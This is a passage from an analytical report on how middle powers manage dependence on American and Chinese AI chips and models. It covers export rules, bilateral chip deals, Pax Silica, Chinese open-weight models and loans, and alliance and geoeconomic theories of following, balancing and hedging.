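0.72 + (0.18 × 0.56) ≈ 0.82.

The operator's nationality also matters less than it did in 2024, because the November 2026 rule on rented chips covers local operators too.

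Legal authority over a company does not guarantee that it will comply. An American operator in Norway must also follow Norwegian law, and the two governments might give it conflicting orders. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington will have to negotiate its claims of authority with host countries.

### What the remedies cost and what they protect

| Remedy | Rough cost | What it protects against | What it does not protect against |
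|---|---|---|---|
| Running models on local machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign cloud service or closed model | A halt in new chips |
| Adapting open weights | Under $10 million per model | Loss of a closed model | Loss of the machines, or of later versions |
| Several suppliers | Extra fees and regular testing | An order against one company | An order against every company in one country |
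| Contract terms | Mostly legal work | Sudden commercial changes | A government order |
| Shared regional capacity | $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | Loss of foreign cloud services on a large scale | A halt in new chips, or exclusion by the partners |

The figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who stress that they are approximate. Local hosting protects a government only if a local organisation runs the machines.

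An open-weight model needs considerable hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 H100s.

That is only enough to hold the model. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors to run it. At the prices in the Supermicro case, servers with 64 B200s would cost about $3 million, before electricity and staff. A ministry could afford that, but one such system can answer only a limited number of requests at once. A national service for hospitals, tax offices and power companies would need many more systems, which would raise the cost to tens of millions of dollars.

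The fallback would also be weaker for some work. In the British and American assessment of July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Woodward and Rogoyski think a model behind the frontier is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code. It would be less useful for finding unknown vulnerabilities before an attacker does.

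CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that open models appeal to foreign customers because no country can suddenly ban their use. That is true of a copy on a ministry's own machines, but many users reach large open models through a website or cloud company, which a government can order to stop offering them. By July 2026 people in Washington were already talking about banning open models, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). China could also restrict later releases. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could control the export of model weights with small additions to its existing rules. A government that wants an open model as insurance should therefore download it in advance and regularly practise switching to it.

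A second supplier protects a customer from an order against the first, but if both are American, it will not help against an order that covers the whole industry. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend suppliers in both leading powers, with an open-weight model as a third option. Using suppliers in both is difficult for a country like the UAE, which has promised Washington to limit its Chinese ties. The US government takes similar precautions. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, a week before the letter to Anthropic, the president told national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

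Contracts are cheap but give little protection against governments. A company that promises six months' notice before retiring a model must still obey an export order, and Anthropic had no advance notice to pass on to customers. An agreement between governments could offer more protection by requiring published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. A later administration could still break it, though that would harm diplomatic relations.

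Small countries can jointly buy computing capacity that none of them could afford alone. After the June shutdown, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each, but will have to import the chips. Even a fairly rich country can't do much at the frontier alone. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

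### GPS and Galileo

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. In their view, the mere possibility of the United States denying access to its Global Positioning System (GPS) was enough to make allies and rivals build alternatives. The history of Galileo, the European system, partly supports them. When the European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, the United States was still deliberately blurring the civilian GPS signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. The blurring ended in May 2000, but European governments still approved Galileo's development in March 2002, despite American objections, when denial was only a possibility.

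Europe had other motives, including jobs and a share of the market for navigation equipment. Canada and Australia faced much the same risk and built no system of their own, while Japan launched satellites that mainly improve GPS coverage over its territory. The risk of losing access can therefore contribute to a decision to build, but for most allies it has not been enough.

Galileo began its first services in December 2016, almost 18 years after it was proposed, and until then Europe had no working replacement of its own for GPS. Private companies that were supposed to share the cost had dropped out in 2007, leaving the European Union to pay. Once Galileo was running, each system could back up the other. When Galileo failed for nearly a week in July 2019, phones kept navigating with GPS.

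Galileo also shows the risk of relying on partners. Britain helped pay for it but lost its right to the encrypted government signal by leaving the European Union. The British government considered building its own system for an estimated £3–5 billion, then dropped the plan in 2020.

European cloud computing is a less encouraging precedent. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls the reaction to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, when Kerry was acting US commerce secretary. Foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a European internet. Thirteen years later, the European Union still gets about 70% of its cloud computing from suppliers outside the bloc. A European cloud industry is harder to build than Galileo because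 it needs thousands of customers to leave services that already work for them. Governments could build Galileo with one public budget, and phone makers could add its signal alongside GPS at little cost.

Frontier AI has the same difficulty, and it also improves much faster than GPS did while Europe was building Galileo. A model that matches today's frontier will be far behind it in two years, so most allies are more likely to keep an open-weight model in reserve than to build a frontier model of their own.

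## What the United States and China offer, and what they ask in return

Most countries will not build frontier models, so they need chips and models from the United States or China, largely on the supplier's terms. The United States mainly offers advanced chips, which are scarce, and attaches detailed written conditions to them. China offers open-weight models, telecommunications equipment, loans and training. It sets few written conditions on AI, and it has hardly any AI chips to spare.

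### The tiered rule of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that set terms of access to AI chips for the whole world at once. Its formal name was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, then made exceptions that depended on the buyer's country:

- Eighteen allies could buy practically without limit. In the European Union they were France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.
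- States under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, could expect a refusal, as could Macau.
- Every other country could import chips up to a ceiling.

The ceiling was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 through 2027, according to a summary by the Trade Compliance Resource Hub. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

A government that promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests could get up to twice as much.

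Countries in the middle group could have hosted far more than 50,000 H100s, because several kinds of purchase fell outside the ceiling. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that any one customer could buy about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. A company from a middle-group country that passed a security review could install up to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. Approved American and allied companies could keep up to a quarter of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, with at most 7% in any one country. Malaysia would therefore have had much more room for data centres owned by Microsoft or Google than for its own.

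Governments in the middle group disliked the rule for different reasons. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, yet they were in the same group as Yemen. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the eighteen allies, so the rule would have created a licensing boundary inside a market where goods otherwise move freely. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that Malaysia would lose the most. The country's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with more than 600 megawatts leased to ByteDance. Companies that wanted approval for more chips also had to show they were cutting supply ties with China, which was expensive for those with Chinese networking equipment.

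The American government set the limits for middle-group companies one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. CSIS argued that a country may accept that it probably won't win a race but will resent being forbidden to enter. The ceiling would also have tightened over time. By the end of 2025, 50,000 H100s were only 0.25% of the world's AI compute.

Some countries stood to gain from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them buy small quantities without one.

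Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it. CSIS had warned that middle-group countries might build a less advanced AI stack together, or turn to Chinese open models, to escape American control. Because the rule never operated, its history can't show whether they would have done either.

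### Deals with one country at a time

The Trump administration has preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. The UAE got its chips after it promised large investments and cut its AI ties with China. The newest deal, from 23 November 2026, is with Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets a limit of 300,000 chips through 2028, a third of them for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. If the chips are as powerful as Nvidia's B200, all 300,000 would equal about 750,000 H100s, fifteen times the ceiling Qatar would have had under the 2025 rule.

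Qatar accepted requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The announcement also mentions a May 2025 economic partnership, worth at least $1.2 trillion by the department's count, that includes Qatari investment in the United States. It does not make the chips conditional on any particular sum. So far Qatar has received only a promise of export permission, and it still has to buy the chips and find customers for them.

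Separate deals let Washington ask more of countries that have more to give, but they make its terms hard to predict. The 2025 rule would have given Malaysia and Qatar the same published ceiling. In November 2026, Malaysia came under a new licence requirement four days before Qatar received its allocation. The Qatari announcement covers the security terms in one sentence, which gives Malaysian officials little idea of what they would have to offer for similar treatment.

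### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program is meant to sell foreign buyers a complete AI stack, from hardware to applications. President Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the government now calls it the American SI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages, and according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), the commerce secretary chooses among them after consulting the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office. American diplomats then offer the chosen packages abroad as a "menu".

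The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that the government had received 78 applications by July 2026. On 16 November the government named the first 33 successful groups, which get diplomatic support, faster reviews of export licences and priority for federal financing. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of them, in which Salesforce, an American business-software company, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud architecture, with its own models and those of other developers. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, without offering the whole stack.

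The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). A government that buys a full package therefore gets a system without Chinese suppliers, even if it makes no promise about its other purchases. Delivery is not guaranteed, because selection for the menu is neither a sale nor an export licence. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) also reports that any federal help is conditional.

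Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the US government may end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The risk is greatest with rich buyers such as Qatar, which can pay for a data centre without an American loan and buy from Nvidia without diplomatic help. Kenya is a better test of whether government support makes a difference. Microsoft and G42's project there stalled because the Kenyan government would not guarantee enough payment, a problem that federal financing could help solve.

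### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF.

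Pax Silica's members have very different things to offer. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* lists the Netherlands, which has ASML, along with India, Qatar and the UAE. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature the same month, and its reasons included secure supply chains and new business for European companies. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement without formally signing.

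The Pax Silica declaration calls for members to coordinate export controls, funding and the screening of technology deals, but Doolpa's *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026) describes it as non-binding. A second document, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that countries signing the statement commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. This commitment extends beyond supply chains to how countries govern AI at home.

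The United States has promised Pax Silica's members less than they might have hoped. In *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, the consultancy BowerGroupAsia expected them to benefit from advanced chips, the American AI stack and relief from some export controls. Singapore was a founding member, but eleven months later the United States added it to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models also made no exception for members. American officials have announced a more modest benefit, an upcoming logistics platform called Pax Pass for members that ship AI supplies through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

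### Trade agreements that include export controls

In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that commits it to align with American export controls and to stop its companies from supplying anything those controls restrict. Washington can end the agreement and restore higher tariffs if Malaysia makes a trade deal with another country that endangers essential American interests. The agreement does not name China. Cambodia signed a similar agreement on the same day. Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* describes wider talks that autumn, which also included export controls and minerals for AI.

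These clauses require more than the chip deals do. Qatar promised to safeguard the chips it receives, while Malaysia promised to follow controls that the United States writes and can change without consulting it. In return, the United States set a 19% tariff on most Malaysian goods and exempted some others, instead of imposing the 25% it had threatened.

The reward has since lost some of its value. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law used to impose these tariffs did not authorise them. Washington can impose tariffs under other laws, so Malaysia still faces a threat, but a smaller one than when it signed. The agreement also takes effect only after each government tells the other that it has completed its domestic legal steps.

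### What China offers

Open-weight models reach more people than anything else China offers. Alibaba released more than 100 in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. Companies decide what to publish, but the government encourages open releases. Jin and colleagues trace official support for open-source technology through China's five-year plans and its 2025 international action plan on AI governance. President Xi Jinping again called for openness and sharing at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026.

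The licences impose few conditions. DeepSeek's R1 can be used and sold for almost any purpose. Moonshot's Kimi K2 licence requires products to display the model's name only if they have more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, thresholds that few adopters will ever reach.

Huawei sells networks, cloud services and whole data centres, often to governments that pay with Chinese loans. In 2019 Kenya agreed to borrow about $170 million from China for a Huawei data centre and related projects in Konza, a planned technology city south of Nairobi. Kenya took on debt, but it didn't have to pay upfront or promise an American company a certain amount of business each year.

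China has also offered training and a role in setting rules. In September 2024 it promised ten AI workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, which would help countries share technology and take part in setting rules. These offers give officials from poorer countries contacts, technical knowledge and a seat in discussions that American and European governments have often dominated, but they don't provide computing power. As the organization's host, China would gain influence over the agenda.

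### Why China has few chips to sell

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei exported a tenth of its chips, foreign buyers would get computing power equal to less than 0.4% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's production is limited because Chinese plants can't buy ASML's most advanced machines and American controls restrict their supply of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese AI companies need more chips than Huawei can make, so every chip it exports adds to the shortage at home.

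Foreign buyers of Huawei's Ascend chips also face a legal risk. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using the chips could violate American export rules, because they had probably been made with American technology. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 units of Ascend hardware, then withdrew the statement within days. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

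### What China asks without writing it down

Chinese loans contain some of the strictest written terms among these offers. *How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examined 100 loan contracts between Chinese state lenders and foreign governments. Many had unusually broad confidentiality clauses. The China Development Bank's contracts treated a break in diplomatic relations with China as a default, which could let the bank demand early repayment. Most of the loans were for projects unrelated to AI, but the contracts show that Chinese state lenders put political conditions in writing.

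Most other conditions must be inferred from what Chinese officials say and do. In 2019 a Danish newspaper published a recording in which a Faroese official said China's ambassador had linked a trade agreement to a 5G contract for Huawei. The ambassador denied it. After Malaysia signed its agreement with Washington in 2025, China's commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns" and asked Malaysia to consider its long-term interests. A government that takes Chinese equipment can reasonably expect similar pressure if it later excludes Huawei or joins American controls. Open-weight models carry the least risk of such pressure, since their makers usually don't know who has downloaded them.

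| Offer | Main written condition | Who decides | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip deals | Security and customer checks | US Commerce Department | The department stops approving exports |
| American AI Exports Program | No Chinese suppliers in the package | Commerce secretary, then the buyer | Washington withdraws its support or refuses a licence |
| Pax Silica | Non-binding promises to coordinate | Each member government | A member leaves or ignores it |
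| Malaysia's trade agreement | Alignment with American export controls | Both governments | Either side terminates it |
| Chinese open-weight models | Light licence terms | The developer, under Chinese law | Only later versions can be withheld |
| Huawei projects with Chinese loans | Repayment and default clauses | Huawei and state lenders | Lenders demand repayment, or Huawei ends support |
| Chinese training | Usually none | Chinese ministries | China stops offering places |

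A cautious government could accept both Chinese models and American chips, as the UAE's AI university has done. Combining American chips with Huawei's equipment is harder, because Washington may see the equipment as a security risk.

### Whether the United States should restrict or promote sales

American officials and experts disagree about how freely to sell AI technology abroad. Some want strict limits to keep rivals from getting the most powerful systems. Others want to sell widely so that the world builds on American technology and has little reason to turn to Huawei.

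Evidence for strict limits comes partly from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot expects much longer gaps between its major releases if it loses access to the chips it rents abroad. China also has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, despite having plenty of electricity, engineers and capital.

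Critics reply that Chinese developers have adapted. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms can substitute for some hardware, and gives DeepSeek as an example. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, powerful Nvidia chips that were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so its success shows what skilled engineers can do with good chips. American laboratories can use the same efficiency methods on far more hardware.

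Jin and colleagues offer broader evidence that controls have unintended effects. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing website GitHub in the weeks around major American policy announcements. Copying of the average Chinese project rose by 0.143 a week, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 a week for the average American project. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute.

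The effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of other developments in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and Meta released its first Llama model three months after that. Both would have increased Chinese interest in open models anyway. Jin and colleagues describe their results as consistent with a response to the controls, and the data support no stronger claim. Even if the controls pushed China towards open models, they may have slowed its work at the frontier.

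Supporters of generous American chip sales often point to mobile networks. Huawei became a major supplier in Africa and Asia when no American company sold a comparable full network, and Washington later struggled to persuade governments to remove its equipment. Supporters fear the same will happen with AI if countries wait years for American licences. The comparison is weak for now, because Huawei had plenty of network equipment to export but has very few AI chips. It will become stronger if Chinese production grows quickly, and a country that had built its data centres around Nvidia by then would have a reason to stay with it.

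The UAE's experience supports selling chips with conditions better than it supports the simplest argument for either restricting sales or promoting them. G42 began to remove Chinese hardware in 2023, when American chips were hard to get and Washington was tightening its rules for the Gulf. The scarcity of chips gave the United States leverage, but G42 would have had little reason to change suppliers if it had expected never to get them. The sales also did not tie the UAE to every layer of American technology, since its AI university built a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

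The case for limiting chip sales is strongest for sales to China itself, while the case for promoting them is strongest for countries that can show where their chips are and who uses them. Malaysia is difficult because it is a large potential market for American technology but has also been a route for smuggled chips and a place where Chinese companies rent chips.

Chatham House criticised Washington in April 2026 for following both strategies at once. By then the administration had opened sales of the H200 to China with a 25% charge, while Congress was considering a bill that would make companies verify where their chips were. Allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan must plan factories around policies that may not last. Customers have the same problem, because a data centre contract can run for five to seven years, while the United States announced its tiered rule, abandoned it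 and introduced a different set of licences within two years.

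## When a country follows, balances or hedges

A government that signs a seven-year data-centre contract has to guess how its supplier's terms will change in that time. It can follow one leading power, accepting that power's terms and limiting ties with the other. It can balance, by building its own capacity or joining with other countries to weaken a leading power's hold. Or it can hedge, by keeping working ties with both so that neither can impose its terms alone.

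Scholars developed these ideas to explain military alliances, where a state could hardly join both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. In AI, a country can combine technology from rivals, for example by running a Chinese model on American chips. It may therefore follow in one layer of the AI stack and hedge in another. It can also balance against a friend, as European governments did when they built the Galileo satellite navigation system while relying on American military protection.

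### Balancing against threats and following for gain

Kenneth Waltz expected states to join the weaker of two coalitions, because the stronger one is more dangerous to them. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, and that the threat a state poses depends on its power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps to explain why Western Europe sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though the United States was the stronger power. In 1950 it produced about 40% of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5%, according to Walt's *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988), but the Soviet Union was closer to Western Europe and looked more dangerous.

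Walt tested the theory on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. In 1946 Iran faced Soviet pressure and a rebel government in its province of Azerbaijan. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation by bringing three members of the pro-Soviet Tudeh party into his cabinet. He expelled them in October, before Washington announced that it would sell Iran military equipment. The American ambassador had encouraged the break, but the United States had made few firm promises. The Soviet threat seems to have mattered more than the American offer.

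Walt concluded that states balance far more often than they follow (or "bandwagon"). He expected weak states without reliable allies to be the most likely to follow. In *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), Schweller objected that Walt had looked only at states under threat, and so had missed those that join the stronger side for gain. He argued that states balance to keep what they have and follow to get something they want. Italy, for example, declared war on France in 1940 to share in Germany's victory, not because Germany forced it to.

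A country that gives up Chinese equipment to obtain American chips may fear neither power, so Schweller's theory fits its choice better than Walt's. Schweller's theory implies that generous sales will attract followers, while Walt's implies that a supplier that looks ready to cut off its customers will drive some of them to build alternatives, however good its products are.

### Hedging as insurance

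Kuik Cheng-Chwee compares hedging to insurance in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*. A hedging state signals that it is not taking sides, spreads its ties widely and takes measures that offset one another, so that it has something to fall back on. A government hedging in AI might rent American cloud services while keeping a Chinese open-weight model ready on its own machines. This means running two systems and perhaps losing the best terms that either supplier offers.

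Kuik judges whether a state will hedge by asking whether it sees a direct threat, whether a reliable protector is available, and how domestic politics shapes its priorities. Malaysia and Vietnam hedge even though both have disputes with China in the South China Sea, while Australia, which has no claim there, balances against China. This is difficult to explain with the simplest version of Walt's theory, because distance and territorial disputes alone would suggest the opposite.

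A country can hedge while keeping closer ties with one power than the other. Kuik (2024), in *Explaining Hedging*, notes that Malaysia calls itself "equidistant" although its defence ties with the United States are much closer than those with China. Kuik also counts Qatar and the UAE among the states that refuse to side fully with one power. Both have accepted American conditions on AI chips.

Governments almost never describe their policy as hedging, because doing so would signal distrust of the countries they want to reassure. Their purchases and contracts are therefore better evidence than their speeches. The term could also cover almost any country that trades with both powers, so a stricter test is whether the government pays to keep a second option it does not currently need.

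### How much a dominant state can ask

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a dominant state, or hegemon, that wants something from a foreign company or government it cannot command. It makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the target accepts only if:

V(Γ) ≥ V(S)

Γ (gamma) stands for the hegemon's whole offer, which consists of the payments and restrictions it demands and the threats that enforce them. V(Γ) is the value of the target's position if the target accepts and complies. S stands for the arrangements that apply if the target refuses, and V(S) is the value of its position under them. In the basic model, a target that refuses keeps its existing arrangements. In other versions, it also loses the hegemon's goods.

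Even in the basic model, a country can gain by accepting a larger power's demands, because threats make some deals possible. For example, a Chinese state bank can lend more to a government that would lose trade with China if it defaulted, and China can then ask for political concessions in return.

The same three economists give a simpler version in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), for a company that cannot produce anything without the hegemon's product:

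0 ≤ Π − T

The zero is what the company earns if it refuses, Π (pi) is its profit from using the product, and T is the payment the hegemon demands. Suppose a data-centre operator would earn $100 million a year with American chips and nothing without them. It would accept demands costing up to $100 million a year. If it could earn $70 million with Chinese chips instead, the limit would fall to $30 million.

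A hegemon can therefore ask for more if it makes acceptance more attractive or refusal more painful. In an example from Maggiori (2026), the US government wants ASML to stop selling to Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC, and can threaten to bring ASML's machines under the foreign direct product rule if the company refuses. Threats are stronger in combination, because a government that would lose chips, access to dollar payments and low tariffs has more reason to comply than one that would lose only chips.

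*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) explains that countries that expect threats start to develop substitutes in advance, while promised rewards give them less reason to do so. Threats can lack credibility because a hegemon that stops selling loses customers. It may still carry out a costly threat against one country so that others believe its next threat.

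The article's formula for an export ban shows how much substitutes matter. Leaving out diminishing returns, it implies that a country keeps this share of its output after the ban:

(1 − Ω)^(1/(σ − 1))

Ω (omega) is the share of its spending on inputs that went to the banned goods. σ (sigma) measures how easily it can replace them, and must be greater than 1. Suppose the formula describes a country's AI services and σ is 3. If the hegemon supplied 95% of the inputs, the country would keep about 22% of its output. At 85%, it would keep 39%. Reducing the hegemon's share from 55% to 45% would help much less, raising the output kept from 67% to 74%.

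So a little diversification can greatly protect a very dependent country. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), by the same economists, reaches the same conclusion about chokepoints in general. It also warns that if every country builds its own substitute, all of them lose the benefits of a large shared system. A hegemon can do better by limiting its own power to coerce, because more countries will stay in its network.

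A country that accepts a hegemon's offer has not necessarily gained from the relationship. It may be better off than if it had refused, but worse off than before the hegemon threatened it. Even when everyone gains, the hegemon can choose the arrangement it prefers, as *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) points out.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A country can follow power A, follow power C or hedge. The value of each option is:

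B − K − rL

B is the benefit, K is the burden of the supplier's conditions, r is the chance that the supplier withdraws access, and L is the loss if it does. Hedging brings less benefit than following A, but a withdrawal does less harm because the country has another supplier.

| Situation | Follow A | Follow C | Hedge | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 − 3 − (0.1 × 10) = 6 | 6 − 2 − (0.1 × 5) = 3.5 | 8 − 2 − (0.1 × 4) = 5.6 | Follow A |
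| The chance of withdrawal rises to 0.3 for A and for hedging | 10 − 3 − (0.3 × 10) = 4 | 3.5 | 8 − 2 − (0.3 × 4) = 4.8 | Hedge |
| A then punishes hedging, cutting its benefit to 6 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 − 2 − (0.3 × 4) = 2.8 | Follow A |
| A also raises the cost of its conditions to 4 | 10 − 4 − (0.3 × 10) = 3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | Follow C |

The country starts to prefer hedging when the chance of withdrawal passes one in six, even though A's products and conditions have not changed. Punishing hedging brings the country back to A, but only because the alternatives are now worse. The country ends up with a value of 4, down from 6 at the start.

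The example also shows how much A can demand. At the start, hedging is worth 5.6, so A's conditions can reduce the value of its offer by at most 10 − 1 − 5.6 = 3.4 before hedging becomes the better choice. When access becomes less reliable, the limit falls to 10 − 3 − 4.8 = 2.2, below the 3 that A is asking. Punishing hedging raises the limit to 3.5, because C's offer is now the best alternative. A could instead have made access reliable again, which would have raised the limit to 3.4 without giving the country a new reason to look for other suppliers.

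The last step depends on C having something to sell, and China has AI models to sell but hardly any chips. If C's benefit were 2 instead of 6, following C would bring the country a negative net benefit, and it would stay with A even if A demanded more. The United States can therefore attach stricter conditions to chips than to models before its customers leave.

The formula leaves out the cost of changing suppliers, which can keep a country with A long after hedging has become the better choice. It also treats the chance of withdrawal as known, though governments can only guess at it. The formula doesn't include balancing because the costs of balancing come first and the benefits may take many years. A government facing an election in two years may therefore reject an investment that would take fifteen years to pay off.

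### Technological swing states

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies "technological swing states", countries with substantial technical and political capacity that can work with both leading powers but cannot impose rules on others. Tran argues that these states gain influence because AI systems are opaque. Even full access to a model's parameters may not explain its answers, so the two powers cannot easily check each other's claims. They have to rely on audits, certificates and formal procedures, which a country that both trust can provide.

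Tran describes three strategies, each with its own example:

- **Delay and hedging.** South Korea is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. After the United States tightened its controls, Seoul obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese factories without applying each time. This gave them time to plan, until Washington signalled in mid-2025 that it might end the exemptions.
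- **Selective alignment.** Singapore works with different partners on particular tasks, such as cybersecurity or digital trade. Its strengths in data rules and digital services are easier to combine with several partners than a chip factory is. Companies have used its 2019 framework for AI governance as a template.
- **Normative intermediation.** India tries to change what governments discuss. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it promoted development and inclusion as aims of AI policy, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

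The examples are better evidence that these countries have influence than that opacity explains it. South Korea's bargaining power comes largely from its memory chips, which would matter just as much if AI models were easy to understand. India's success with diplomatic language does not show that either leading power changed its behaviour. Singapore's reputation for careful rules did not spare it from the American licence requirement of November 2026. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a start, and does not assume that the governments planned these strategies.

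### Four options for middle powers

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends four approaches, each of which changes a different part of the calculation in the worked example. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, which should make withdrawal less likely because other countries would lose access to something they need. It can align with one of the leading powers, which may bring the largest benefit but means accepting that power's conditions. It can share sovereignty with other countries, for example by buying compute together, so that it loses less by refusing a bad offer. Or it can hedge by using AI from several countries, which limits the loss if one supplier withdraws.

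A country can combine these approaches. The Netherlands specialises through ASML and shares sovereignty through the European Union. Most countries have less choice, because few have a company that the whole industry depends on, and a group of small buyers still needs someone to sell it chips.

### Whether a country can stay neutral

*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that whether countries can stay neutral depends mostly on whether the leading powers treat AI as a weapon or a product. If both treat it as a weapon, they will share their best systems only with trusted partners, so other countries will need a patron and will have to prove that they can guard chips and models against theft. If both treat it as a product, like oil, a country with enough income can buy from either and remain neutral.

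According to the article, a mixture of the two would be hardest for middle powers. The United States might restrict its technology to protect its lead while China, unable to catch up, spreads cheaper technology freely. A country would then have to choose between expensive access to frontier technology and cheap access to less advanced technology. It could regret choosing the cheaper option if frontier technology later became vital to its security.

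The situation at the end of 2026 is closest to this mixture, though the United States also promotes its technology abroad and China has its own restrictions. For now, a country can stay neutral much more easily when choosing models than when choosing chips.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control essential steps in making chips, even if they cannot use that control freely, so AI Frontiers goes too far in claiming that middle powers control none of the compute, model weights or advanced systems they need. The claim is much closer to the truth for low-income countries, which the article says are likely to have particularly little leverage.

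### Whether the terms decide

The worked example assumes that a country compares the terms on offer and picks the best. This assumption can be tested only if "terms" is limited to the chips, services and models on offer, the conditions attached to them, and the risk of losing access. If military protection, votes and friendship also count as benefits, any choice can be called the best deal.

Walt's study of the Middle East gives reason not to expect too much from such offers, since it found that foreign aid by itself was a weak cause of alignment and rarely gave the donor much leverage. But both superpowers gave aid during the Cold War, so a government that lost one donor could often turn to the other. Advanced chips are much harder to replace. The reasoning of Clayton and colleagues implies that chips should give a supplier more influence than aid did, while AI models, which both the United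 States and China offer, should give it less.

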